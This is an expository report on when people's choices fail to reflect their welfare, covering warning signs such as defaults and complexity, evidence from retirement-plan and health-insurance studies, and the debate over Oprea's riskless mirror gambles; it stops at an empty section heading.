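# Revealed and normative preferences: criteria for telling when they diverge

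## What the criteria are and what a warning sign can show

Economists, and the governments and firms they advise, often treat what people choose as evidence of what is good for them. This practice draws on the idea of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Suppose a woman walks into a café where tea and coffee cost the same, and buys tea. An economist who saw only the purchase would say that she prefers tea, because ranking tea above coffee would explain it. Her revealed preference is the ranking under which each of her observed choices would be the highest-ranked option available to her. She need not have thought about this ranking, but her choices must be consistent. If she buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, at the same prices and with nothing else changed, no ranking that puts one drink strictly above the other fits both purchases.

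A person's normative preference ranks options by her actual interests, that is, by the welfare each would bring her, which in this literature means how well off she would be. Her choices may not express this ranking. Suppose she buys tea because she misread the board and thought the coffee had run out. Her purchase still reveals a preference for tea over coffee, though coffee may have been better for her.

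A third term, the frame, covers features of how a choice is presented, such as the default (the outcome a person gets by doing nothing) or the order of the options. In a 2016 paper on welfare and inconsistent choice, the economist Douglas Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who must order his lunch a week ahead. He may pick the salad if someone asks him at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, and the sandwich at 4 pm, when he is hungry. Both choices are for the same lunch, so the time of asking looks like a frame.

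However, it is a frame only by assumption. As Bernheim points out, Norman might care about what he orders and when he orders it, as well as what he eats. The two orders would then be different goods, and his choices would be consistent. The economists Dalton and Ghosal quote two definitions side by side. Rubinstein and Salant define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects choice, which makes irrelevance sound like a fact about the world. Bernheim and Rangel define an "ancillary condition" as a feature of the choice environment that a social planner does not treat as relevant when evaluating outcomes, so somebody has to decide what is relevant. The second definition is closer to what analysts do, because they call a feature of presentation a frame when they *assume* it does not affect how good the outcome is.

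### Why economists usually treat the two preferences as one

Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, traces to Pareto the rule that economists should judge a policy by the preferences of the people it affects, not by what a planner thinks is good for them. This rule gives economists a good reason to infer preferences from choices, since choices are the obvious place to look for them.

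Bernheim sets out three premises for inferring people's welfare from their choices. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being; coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements; and those preferences guide our choices, because when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves. If all three hold, an economist who can't observe whether Norma would be better off with a salad than with a sandwich can infer the answer from which she would choose. Bernheim defends the first premise on the grounds that it is her life and nobody else has access to how she feels. He drops the second and qualifies the other two.

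Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, describes the consensus among economists before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s. They assumed that a person's preferences rank every pair of outcomes, obey the standard rules of consistency, do not change with irrelevant features of the situation, and are revealed in choice. Experiments then found systematic violations of the second and third assumptions. Even so, Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that economists still prefer to forecast behaviour by assuming incentive compatibility, roughly that people do what best serves their own aims.

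### The 2008 paper and its five warning signs

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) looked for a position between accepting every choice as a guide to welfare and rejecting them all. They open with two cases. In the first, a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They see no reason to doubt her choice, and say the government should respect her preference and ice cream parlours should cater to it. In the second, a worker puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's stock, and they say economists should not simply assume that she has acted in her best interest.

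They trust the child's choice and doubt the adult's, so maturity cannot be what separates the cases. The problem with the worker's choice to hold her employer's stock is that she can lose her job and her savings together if the firm fails, and she gets nothing in exchange for the extra risk. The US Congressional Research Service (2003) states that for any expected return from employer stock, some diversified portfolio offers the same return with less risk. But in a survey by the financial company John Hancock, cited by Beshears and colleagues, workers on average rated their employer's stock as *less* risky than a diversified fund. After the energy company Enron collapsed and wiped out its employees' retirement accounts, 40% of investors in a John Hancock poll still thought their company's stock safer than a diversified stock portfolio, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investors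 tend to be too optimistic*.

The poll supports only a suspicion about the worker, because most respondents did not share the belief and she may be one of them. Workers also don't always choose to hold company stock. NBER's *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* reports that company stock made up 62% of the assets in Enron's 401(k) plan (the usual American workplace retirement account) at the end of 2000. Part of that stock came from Enron, which paid its own contributions in shares. Employees also put a large fraction of their discretionary money into company stock, and only those purchases can reveal anything about what they wanted.

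The example is also dated. Vanguard, a large manager of such plans, found that 2% of participants held more than a fifth of their account in company stock in 2025, down from 6% in 2016, according to InvestmentNews' *Auto-enrollment, retirement plan adoption rates hit new highs in 2025, says Vanguard*. It is still a good example because we can say fairly precisely what the worker may have misunderstood.

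Beshears and colleagues drew on cases like hers to identify five conditions under which revealed and normative preferences are more likely to diverge. They call these conditions "red flags". This report calls them warning signs, and calls a choice flagged if at least one of them is present when it is made.

- Passive choice: the person ends up with the default without having actively chosen it.
- Complexity: the options are numerous or hard to compare, or their consequences lie far off.
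- Limited personal experience: the person has had little feedback from which to learn what suits her.
- Third-party marketing: someone else has worked to influence what she picks.
- Choices over time: the costs and the benefits fall at different dates.

The child's choice at the ice cream counter would ordinarily show none of the five warning signs. She asked for the chocolate, there were only two flavours, she has presumably eaten both before, nobody was promoting either, and she eats it on the spot. The worker's choice may well show four. It is complex, it concerns a retirement she has never experienced, its results arrive decades later, and her employer may have encouraged her to buy company stock. If the plan put her savings into that stock unless she objected, her choice shows all five.

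Beshears and colleagues claim only that these factors make a disparity more likely. They do not say that a flagged choice is a mistake, and they grant that accepting a default could in theory be a conscious and meaningful decision. The list also does not show what the person wants instead. If the worker has misjudged the risk of her employer's stock, she might prefer to buy a broad stock fund or government bonds, or to keep a tenth of her savings in the firm out of loyalty. The complexity of her decision is not evidence for any of these over the others. Finding out what she wants takes further methods, and the paper reviews six.

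### A warning sign as a diagnostic test

A warning sign can make a mistake much more likely or only slightly more likely, and an invented example helps show what determines how much. The sign is like a medical test, and the disease is a mistake, which for now means a choice that goes against the person's normative preference. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 choices are mistakes, and that the sign appears in 80% of the mistakes and 30% of the sound choices.

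| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound choices | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| All choices | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the 400 flagged choices, 160 are mistakes, which is 40%. By Bayes' rule:

P(mistake | sign) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40

A flagged choice has a 40% probability of being a mistake, double the 20% for all choices, but it is still more likely to be sound than not. An analyst who overruled all 400 flagged choices would be wrong 240 times. Unflagged choices are less likely to be mistakes, but 40 of the 600, about one in fifteen, still are.

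The share of flagged choices that are mistakes depends heavily on how common mistakes were to begin with. If the sign is exactly as good as before but only 5% of all choices are mistakes, that share drops to about 12%. If half of all choices are mistakes, it rises to about 73%. The same sign can therefore justify serious concern in one market but little in another.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as their number suggests if they tend to occur together. If a second sign had the same rates as the first and occurred independently of it, both among mistakes and among sound choices, 64% of the choices showing both would be mistakes. If the second sign always appears when the first does, the figure stays at 40%. The five signs on the list do overlap to some extent. Beshears and colleagues note that complexity makes people more likely to accept defaults,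 so a complex choice that ended at the default is weaker evidence of a mistake than two independent signs would be.

An analyst could fill in only the bottom row of the table from real data. One can usually check whether a choice was passive or complex, and so count the flagged choices. The other three inputs (the overall rate of mistakes, the rate of the sign among mistakes, and its rate among sound choices) require knowing which choices were mistakes. The analyst can learn very little from the bottom row alone. If the sign appeared in 40% of mistakes and also in 40% of sound choices, the analyst would again count 400 flagged choices out of 1,000, but the sign would not help tell mistakes from sound choices.

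A doctor can learn a screening test's error rates by comparing its results with biopsies, but choice data seldom come with an independent check of this kind. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a household that saves little. It may care much less about the future than about the present and have forecast its later health costs correctly, or it may care a good deal about the future and have underestimated those costs. The savings data look the same in both cases, but if people are entitled to weigh the future as they like, the low saving is a mistake only in the second. Mistakes are easier to identify when one option is worse in every respect, because choosing it is hard to justify whatever a person's tastes. However, error rates measured in such a setting may not apply in others.

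Some warning signs also can't identify which individuals have made a mistake, because they apply to a whole class of decisions. Every decision about retirement saving is a choice over time, so that sign can't distinguish workers who have made a mistake from those who haven't. It still gives an analyst reason to be more careful with decisions about retirement saving than with decisions about ice cream.

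### The order of work

This suggests using the warning signs only to select which choices to examine, then testing those choices for mistakes before deciding what to conclude about the person's interests. Looking for the signs is quick, while establishing that a particular choice was a mistake is slow. In the invented example, an analyst with time to examine 400 choices would find 160 mistakes by examining flagged ones, against about 80 by picking at random. Bernheim divides the work similarly. His first step identifies the choices that deserve deference, and his second builds a standard of welfare from them.

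The test for a mistake is circular if a mistake is defined as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. The analyst has to know those preferences to find the mistakes, but to learn them from the choices that were not mistaken, the analyst has to find the mistakes first. The working definition in the example above has this defect, which did no harm there only because the numbers were invented. Bernheim avoids the circularity by defining a mistake by what the person misunderstood about the options.

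Sugden objects more fundamentally that the notion of a "true preference", and therefore of a "bias", has no empirical grounding. Someone who unexpectedly wins a competition might have to choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. If she sees both prizes as gains, she may prefer the gamble. If she already feels €100 richer, she may see the gamble as risking a loss of €100 and decline it. The same person could see the choice either way, and Sugden thinks it makes no sense to ask which decision shows her true preference and which is biased. Bernheim defends choice as the basis of welfare economics, but he also doubts that people have a complete ranking of options in their minds. He thinks it more likely that they weigh their options afresh when they have to decide.

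A frame may change what a person picks without her having made a mistake, and on some questions she may have no settled normative preference for her choices to contradict. An analyst who shows that a flagged choice would reverse under another frame has shown that one choice is not enough evidence of the person's normative preference. Determining whether either choice was an error requires separate evidence.

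## Passive choice: did the person decide at all?

Defaults are among the easier frames to test because employers sometimes change the default without changing the options. If people would have ended up with something else under a different default, their outcome is poor evidence of what they wanted.

Most of the evidence comes from workplace retirement plans. Under an opt-in rule, new employees stay out of the plan unless they sign up, while automatic enrolment puts them in unless they opt out. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that switched from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees belonged to the plan under opt-in, compared with 86% to 96% under automatic enrolment. Three of the four firms added large matching contributions to employees' savings, so staying out was expensive.

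The switch to automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points, so for at least half of the employees at each firm, the default determined whether they joined. The records don't show which employees these were. An employee who stayed in the plan may have wanted to join, or she may never have thought about it. An employee who opted out had to act, so we learn more from her choice.

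The check has to cover each part of a decision separately. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, note that about three-quarters of participants under automatic enrolment at first keep both the default contribution rate and the default investments. Someone may have wanted to join without thinking about how much to save.

Comparing choices under opt-in and automatic enrolment requires data from both defaults, which will become scarcer in the United States. According to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically, so those firms will have no opt-in group for comparison.

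### Why people stay with the default

Four explanations are common, and they have different implications for welfare.

One reason people stay at a default is procrastination. At a company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Waiting one more day makes very little difference, so the delay can go on for years. An employee like this never decided that the default rate was right for her, and by her own account it was too low.

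Another employee may stay at the default because she takes it as advice. She has then decided to trust her employer, and how well she does depends on whether the employer deserved that trust. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) analyses records from an American insurance firm that set the default contribution at 3% of salary but matched contributions up to 6%. An employee who stayed at 3% because she took it as a recommendation gave up half of the available match.

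A third possibility is inattention. If the employee didn't know she had a choice, or forgot about it, the outcome is no evidence of her preference.

Finally, switching may be more trouble than it is worth. Suppose a different contribution rate would be worth $30 to an employee, but she would pay $50 to avoid the evening of paperwork needed to switch. She is right to keep her current rate. We learn only that the difference between the two rates is worth less than $50 to her, and she might have stayed just as readily if the default had been the other rate. But paperwork alone can't explain most cases. The economist Stefano DellaVigna estimated that a worker earning $40,000 with a 50% match would forgo $1,200 by staying at a default of zero, and few people would give up that much to avoid filling in a form. The effort of working out how much to save is a more plausible obstacle.

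### An experiment that separates the causes

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so an experimenter can try the remedies separately and see which gets people to leave the default. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, did this with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Every employee got a savings account linked to their salary. For a random half, 5% of salary went into the account each month unless they changed the rate, and for the other half the default was zero. Anyone could choose a rate from 0% to 10% by contacting human resources in person or by phone, email or text message. In a separate draw, a third of the employees got a 50% match, a third a 25% match and a third no match.

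After two months, 28% of employees with the zero default were contributing, compared with 68% of those with the 5% default. Among employees with no match, 1% of those with the zero default and 48% of those with the 5% default were contributing. The 5% default raised participation by about as much as a 50% match did.

The employees knew that a lottery had set their default, so advice can't explain this gap. Hardly anybody picked 5% on purpose, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. A default can therefore have a large effect even when nobody takes it as a recommendation, but this result doesn't show how much advice matters in an ordinary firm, where managers choose the default.

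Switching also took little effort. In a survey, 87% of employees said they fully understood the account, and over 70% knew they could change their rate by calling human resources. More than a quarter may not have known, so the difficulty of switching is a weaker explanation than the others but can't be ruled out.

To test for inattention, Blumenstock and colleagues sent some employees a text message with their current rate and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 switched that day or the next. They then offered a different random group a phone consultation about their savings, and 54 of 469 (11.5%) switched. Of those 54, 47 had asked for help calculating what they would save at different rates. This suggests that the arithmetic was an obstacle, although some employees may have asked for help because they already meant to switch.

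The experimenters also measured present bias, the extra weight that people give to immediate costs and benefits, because it can lead them to put off a tedious task again and again. Employees at the 90th percentile of present bias were 9 percentage points more likely to stay at their default than those at the 10th. But the measure on its own accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed.

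Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the default effect comes largely from present bias and the mental effort of planning. Their evidence favours this explanation over inattention, but it doesn't explain why most of those who stayed with the default did so. They acknowledge that even the consultation led only a small fraction to switch. Some of the others had already switched before anyone called them, and some were presumably content with the default.

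After six months the matches ended, and every employee had to say whether to go on saving. Among those who had started with a zero default and no match, 34% said yes, though only 1% had been contributing two months into the trial. Staying out had therefore not meant rejecting the account.

But the old default still affected what employees chose. Across all the plans, 50% of employees who had started at 5% chose to continue, against 40% of those who had started at zero. Survey answers suggest that some of those who had started at 5% had learned they could afford to save. Treating the default as a mere frame assumes that it doesn't change people's preferences, which is less safe to assume once they have lived with it for months.

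### What can be inferred from two defaults

Even without knowing why people follow a default, an analyst who has data from two defaults can learn something about what they prefer. Goldin and Reck worked out how. Suppose that 40% of employees enrol under opt-in and 90% under automatic enrolment, and that nobody acts against the default, in the sense of joining only when she has to sign up and leaving only when she has to opt out. Anyone who signs up under opt-in would then also stay in under automatic enrolment, and anyone who opts out would also have stayed out under opt-in. That gives the following shares:

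| What the employee would do | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Enrol under either default | 40% |
| Stay out under either default | 10% |
| Follow the default | 50% |

Half of the employees choose consistently. Of these, the share who enrol is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80

or 80%. The calculation works even if the analyst sees each employee only once, under one default, and can't pick out the followers among those who went along with it.

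We don't know what share of the followers prefer enrolment. If that share is f, the share of all employees who prefer enrolment is 0.40 + 0.50 × f, which ranges from 40% if no followers prefer it to 90% if all of them do.

Goldin and Reck need four assumptions for this result. The default must not change which outcome an employee prefers. The people observed under one default must be comparable to those observed under the other, which random assignment would guarantee. Those who would choose the same option under both defaults must prefer it, and nobody may choose an option only when it is not the default.

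If some people do act against the default, the range widens. In the example, up to 10% of employees could do this, and the share who prefer enrolment could then be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

I find the third assumption the most doubtful. Some employees may stay out under both defaults because they give too much weight to this month's pay. The method counts this consistency as a preference for staying out, whatever their longer-term interests. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the method corrects for mistakes caused by the default, but not for mistakes that people make under every default.

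At the insurance firm, 49.1% of employees enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under automatic enrolment. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. The share of all employees who preferred to be in the plan lies between 49.1% and 85.9%, or between 35% and 100% if some people may reject whichever option is the default.

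To narrow the range, we have to assume something about the followers. They were probably less keen on the plan than the consistent employees, because in demographic groups where more employees chose consistently, more of the consistent employees also preferred enrolment. If we assume only that the followers were no keener, between 49.1% and 77.7% of the whole firm preferred enrolment. The upper figure comes from the simplest assumption, that the followers had the same preferences as everyone else.

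Goldin and Reck also tried two assumptions that were more specific. If followers had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, 75% of all employees preferred enrolment. If people instead followed the default because they had little to gain from switching, the estimate is about 69%. All these estimates imply that most employees preferred enrolment, but that result depends on assumptions about preferences the followers never expressed.

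An experiment can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the firm in the invented example gives a random group of new employees a much simpler form, and 45% of this group enrol under opt-in and 80% under automatic enrolment. The share of followers falls from 50% to 35%. Of the 15 in every 100 employees who now decide for themselves, 5 join and 10 stay out, so only a third of them prefer enrolment. The share of all employees who prefer enrolment must now lie between 45% and 80%, a narrower range than before. If the remaining followers are like the ones who stopped following, that share is about 57%, compared with the 80% we would get by assuming that followers resemble the original consistent choosers. This method works only if the form makes choosing easier without making the plan more or less attractive.

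There is also a philosophical reason to draw conclusions only about the consistent choosers. If Sugden's doubts about true preferences apply to the followers, f has no true value to estimate.

### Making people choose

An active decision avoids the problem of people who follow the default by removing the default and making everyone state a choice. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial firm that did this more or less by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The form came with others that the law required them to submit, and human resources reminded anyone who forgot. Only about 5% never returned it. The firm left them out of the plan, so there was a default, but the firm didn't advertise it.

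The firm then moved to a telephone system, and new employees had to call to enrol. Carroll and colleagues compared employees hired between January and July 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998. The form raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after starting, employees who had filled it in were saving at rates that would have taken thirty months to reach under the opt-in system.

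In November 1997 the plan also began to offer loans and more investment funds, and to let employees enrol on any day. Before, anyone who declined had to wait until the following January. Carroll and colleagues think the changes made the plan more attractive, so the true effect of the form would be larger than their estimate. They can't separate the effect of requiring an answer from any effect of using paper rather than a telephone.

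According to Beshears and colleagues, enrolment under active decisions falls between the opt-in and automatic rates, slightly closer to the automatic one. In the 40% and 90% example, that would be a little above 65%. If inertia were the only problem, this figure might be the share of employees who prefer to be in the plan.

However, a forced answer can also mislead. A person who doesn't know how much she will need in retirement still has to write something down, and in the data her guess will look just like a considered choice. She also has to answer in her first month at a new job, which may be a bad time to decide, and having to answer doesn't stop someone from overweighting the present. The Afghan employees had to make an active decision too, and their answers still depended on a default assigned by lottery months earlier.

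For these reasons, Carroll and colleagues don't recommend active decisions everywhere. In their model, which judges welfare by people's preferences without present bias, active decisions work best when people procrastinate a lot and differ widely in how much they should save. A firm might employ both young single parents who are short of cash and older workers who need to build up savings quickly, and no one savings rate would suit them all. A default is better when most people would want the same thing, such as a low-fee index fund, or when they know too little to choose well.

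### How long the effect lasts

The early studies mostly measured enrolment in the first months or years of a job. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines how much automatic enrolment and automatic escalation add to saving over a longer period. Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rate rises over time unless she objects. Choi, Laibson and Beshears worked on both this paper and the 2008 paper on warning signs.

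Both effects were modest. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, and escalation added another 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on the version of the paper. Choi and colleagues found that only about 40% of employees with escalation as their default accepted the first increase, and more opted out later. People also changed jobs often, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew much of their savings when they left.

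*Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research, covers firms that adopted automatic enrolment and escalation together. Researchers initially estimated that new employees at these firms would save 3.5% of income more than earlier ones, but the gap fell to 0.8% once they used people's actual behaviour. A reader's email quoted in *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, described this as the "crown jewel" of research on nudges losing 76% of its effect. But the correction applies to saving, and the large gaps in early enrolment remain.

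Part of the enrolment gap closes with time, because people under opt-in catch up. In one comparison in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of employees who joined before automatic enrolment were participating after one month, and 80% after twenty. If the opt-in rate in the earlier example rose from 40% to 80% while the automatic rate stayed at 90%, the followers would fall from 50% of employees to 10%. Many of those who looked like followers at six months would only have been slow to enrol. The share who prefer enrolment would then lie between 80% and 90%.

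Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the choices of long-serving employees, who have had time to learn and to get around to signing up. But employees who stay differ from those who leave. Goldin and Reck found that people likely to leave within two years were more likely than others to prefer staying out of the plan. At the firm they studied, employees who left before two years lost the employer's contributions. An analyst who looks only at long-serving employees would miss the people with the best reason not to join.

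The withdrawals are also hard to interpret. Someone who takes her money out when she changes jobs may never have wanted to save it, or she may have wanted to but needed the cash. Withdrawing is at least an active choice, but it needs checking like any other.

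## Complexity and limited experience: did the person understand the options?

People can actively choose an option without understanding it. An employee may fill in every line of her enrolment form and still not know what a bond fund is, or that her employer will match part of what she saves. People are more likely to misunderstand complex options, and those with limited experience find it harder to discover their mistake.

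### What complexity does to choices

Beshears and colleagues describe three effects of complexity. It delays choice, because solving a hard problem takes a lot of effort before it brings any benefit. It steers people away from more complicated options. It also adds noise, meaning that some people pick a complicated option only because they misjudge its value.

American retirement plans offer evidence of the delay and the steering. In the mid-2000s the average plan had 14 investment options, and employees could typically contribute any percentage of their pay up to 15% or 20%. Beshears and colleagues cite a study by Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, which compared longer and shorter menus and found that participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every 10 extra funds. Iyengar and Kamenica made a similar comparison and found that employees held 3.3 percentage points less of their savings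 in shares for every 10 extra funds.

The figure for shares is a problem for anyone who infers people's attitudes to risk from their portfolios. If the longer menu is the cause, an employee choosing from 30 funds will hold about 6.6 percentage points less in shares than she would with 10. She will look more cautious, though her attitude to risk is the same. But these comparisons can't rule out that firms with long menus differ from other firms in other ways that affect saving.

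Better evidence comes from two firms that let employees who had not yet joined the plan accept a ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the other options remained available. Many of these employees had evidently stayed out for some reason other than a dislike of saving. Some may have taken the ready-made combination as a recommendation, so the rise could reflect advice as well as simplicity. Still, a rise this large suggests that the number of options is a poor measure of how hard people find a decision.

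Options are also harder to understand when their consequences are distant. For example, a household may underestimate its later health costs because it has not heard that US government forecasters expected health care spending to grow by 7.2% a year between 2005 and 2015, which would double it in ten years.

### When errors average out

Noise matters less if it averages out. Suppose every employee at a firm would do best to save 10% of her pay, but half mistakenly save 7% and the other half 13%. The average is still right, even though every employee chose the wrong rate. Beshears and colleagues accept averages as evidence in cases like this, but they warn that people may differ in ways that don't show up in an average. The data would look the same if 7% were the best rate for half of the employees and 13% for the other half, and a rule that made everyone save 10% would then give every employee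 the wrong rate.

Averages are misleading when errors lean in one direction. Beshears and colleagues think this is likely with employer stock, and they also mention that the average can be skewed even when optimism and pessimism are evenly balanced. Suppose the ideal holding is zero, and half of the workers are too optimistic about the stock and half are too pessimistic. The optimists put 10% of their savings into it. The pessimists would like to bet against it, but the plan doesn't let them, so they hold none. The average holding is then 5% instead of zero.

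Random errors also distort the results when people choose between two options. If 90% of people would be better off with option A, but one person in five picks at random, the share choosing A will be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

or 82%. The more people pick at random, the closer this share moves to 50%. An analyst who sees an even split can't tell whether people want different things or don't know what they are choosing.

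### Options that are worse whatever happens

Economists call an option dominated when another one would leave the chooser better off whatever happened. Health insurance provides good examples, since plans often differ only in their premium and their deductible, which is the amount the patient pays before the insurance starts to cover her bills. In this invented case, both plans pay everything above the deductible:

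| | Premium | Deductible | Total cost with no medical bills | Total cost with $5,000 of bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-deductible plan | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| High-deductible plan | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $2,200 |

The high-deductible plan costs $800 less in a healthy year, $300 less in a bad one, and between $300 and $800 less at every level of medical bills in between. So neither poor health nor a fear of risk can justify paying for the low-deductible plan.

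Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible plan at roughly half of firms. Choosing it typically saves over $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk. They suggest that this can happen simply because employers pass on to their staff the large difference in average cost between the two kinds of plan.

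An employee who picks the low-deductible plan at one of these firms has probably made a mistake, but she may have a reason for it. Under the high-deductible plan, if she fell ill in January, she could owe the whole $1,000 at once, while the premium savings would arrive month by month, and she might not have the cash.

A dominated choice also doesn't show what caused the mistake. Beshears and colleagues describe employees over the age of 59½ who were not getting their full employer match. They could have contributed, collected the match and withdrawn the money without a penalty, so they were turning down free money. A two-page survey that explained the match did not lead those outside the plan to enrol. Perhaps they didn't understand the explanation, or perhaps they understood it but never got around to signing up.

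Most choices are harder to judge because no option is worse in every respect. Older Americans choosing a Medicare drug plan, for example, have to weigh premiums against what they would pay at the pharmacy. Suppose a retiree picks a plan that costs her $300 a year more in total than another plan covering the same drugs. She may have looked only at the premium, which is easier to find than the likely pharmacy costs. Or she may like the insurer's service, or want protection in case she needs an expensive drug next year.

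Economists disagree about how common mistakes are in this market, and much of the dispute is about which of these reasons to allow. An analyst who assumes that retirees care only about cost and financial risk will count the $300 as a loss, which is wrong if the retiree was paying for better service. Another analyst might call a choice a mistake only if no consistent set of tastes could explain it. That test will miss many mistakes, because a liking for one insurer could explain almost any purchase from it. More data on prices won't settle the dispute, because the two analysts disagree about what else retirees value.

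Finding a better plan can take more effort than it is worth, as can switching away from a default. For this reason, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice "improvable" rather than mistaken if someone with the same aims and information, but better at working out the answer, would have chosen differently.

### Measuring complexity independently

An analyst who treats a problem's complexity as a reason to distrust people's choices has to measure that complexity independently of those choices. If the only evidence that the problem is complex is that people choose strangely when they face it, the argument is circular.

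One solution is to score a problem by its features before looking at what anyone chose. With gambles, a useful feature is how much the possible payoffs of two options differ, beyond the difference in their averages. Compare two choices:

- $10 for certain, or $12 for certain
- $10 for certain, or a 40% chance of $30

In each case the alternative to the $10 is worth $2 more on average. Choosing between $10 and $12 is easy. The gamble pays $20 more than the certain sum 40% of the time and $10 less 60% of the time, so the average gap between the payoffs is 0.4 × $20 + 0.6 × $10 = $14. Of this, $2 comes from the difference in averages, and the other $12 is a rough measure of how much the person has to weigh.

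An analyst can check a score like this by taking problems that have a right answer and seeing whether people make more errors where the score is high. But the score describes only the problem, so a pension form gets the same score whether an accountant or a school-leaver fills it in.

Another solution is to ask people how sure they are that they chose well. Enke and Graeber, whom Bernheim and colleagues cite, call this doubt "cognitive uncertainty" and link it to choices that respond too little when the terms change. For example, someone who is unsure how to value a gamble might pay only slightly more for it when the chance of winning doubles. Economists have also used cognitive uncertainty to explain some of people's apparent impatience. But in their own experiment with risky choices, Bernheim and colleagues found that less confident participants responded more strongly to changes in the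 terms.

Confidence also doesn't show that a choice was sound. A worker who wrongly believes that her employer's stock is safer than a diversified fund may be completely sure of it. At best, a low confidence rating is a reason to doubt a choice.

### Riskless versions of risky choices

A third approach is to keep a problem's complexity but remove the feature that people's tastes are supposed to respond to. Oprea (2024) did this with gambles in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. In what is called the fourfold pattern, people tend to value a small chance of winning money above its average payoff and a large chance below it, and these attitudes reverse for losses. Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) explains the pattern by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

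The explanation for a choice matters for welfare. If a woman pays $5 for a 10% chance of $25, she is paying twice what the gamble is worth on average. She has got what she wanted if she enjoys long shots, but she may have wasted $2.50 if she couldn't work out the gamble's value.

Oprea asked 184 people online to value 12 gambles, each described as 100 boxes containing sums of money. In one gamble, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing, and the participant would get the contents of one box opened at random. The same people valued a riskless "mirror" of each gamble, which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100. The mirror of the $25 gamble was therefore worth exactly $22.50, and anyone who valued it differently was making a mistake, because there was no risk to like or dislike.

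The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Participants who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle. In a version with students and five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker overall, and 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Oprea concludes that much of what economists take for attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of turning a list of amounts and chances into a single value, and that policy should not cater to it.

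Critics replied that the participants had misunderstood the experiment. In a comment on the original paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly, but still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave incoherent answers.

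Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern on their own. If the scale runs from $0 to $25, people who answer at random will average $12.50. This is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance, as prospect theory predicts. People who are careless with the gambles would presumably be careless with the mirrors too, so carelessness could also explain the correlation between the two.

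In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through them. He also objects to his critics' use of the median. Suppose six people out of ten value a mirror correctly at $2.50 and the other four say $6. The median is $2.50, as if no one had made an error, but the mean is $3.90. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of the mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern, and about three-quarters of the wrong valuations were off in the direction prospect theory predicts.

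Both sides can be right about the data. Most people who answered the questions correctly could value a mirror, and the errors of the rest tended to go in one direction. But careless answers would produce errors in the same direction, so the direction doesn't show that complexity caused them. The critics' strongest evidence is that most people who understood the rules valued the mirrors correctly and still showed the fourfold pattern in the gambles, so something about risk itself seems to affect their choices.

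In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he wants to replace prospect theory with complexity and notes that prospect theory has always been descriptive. It could describe people's choices accurately even if many of those choices were mistakes.

### Two measures with opposite results

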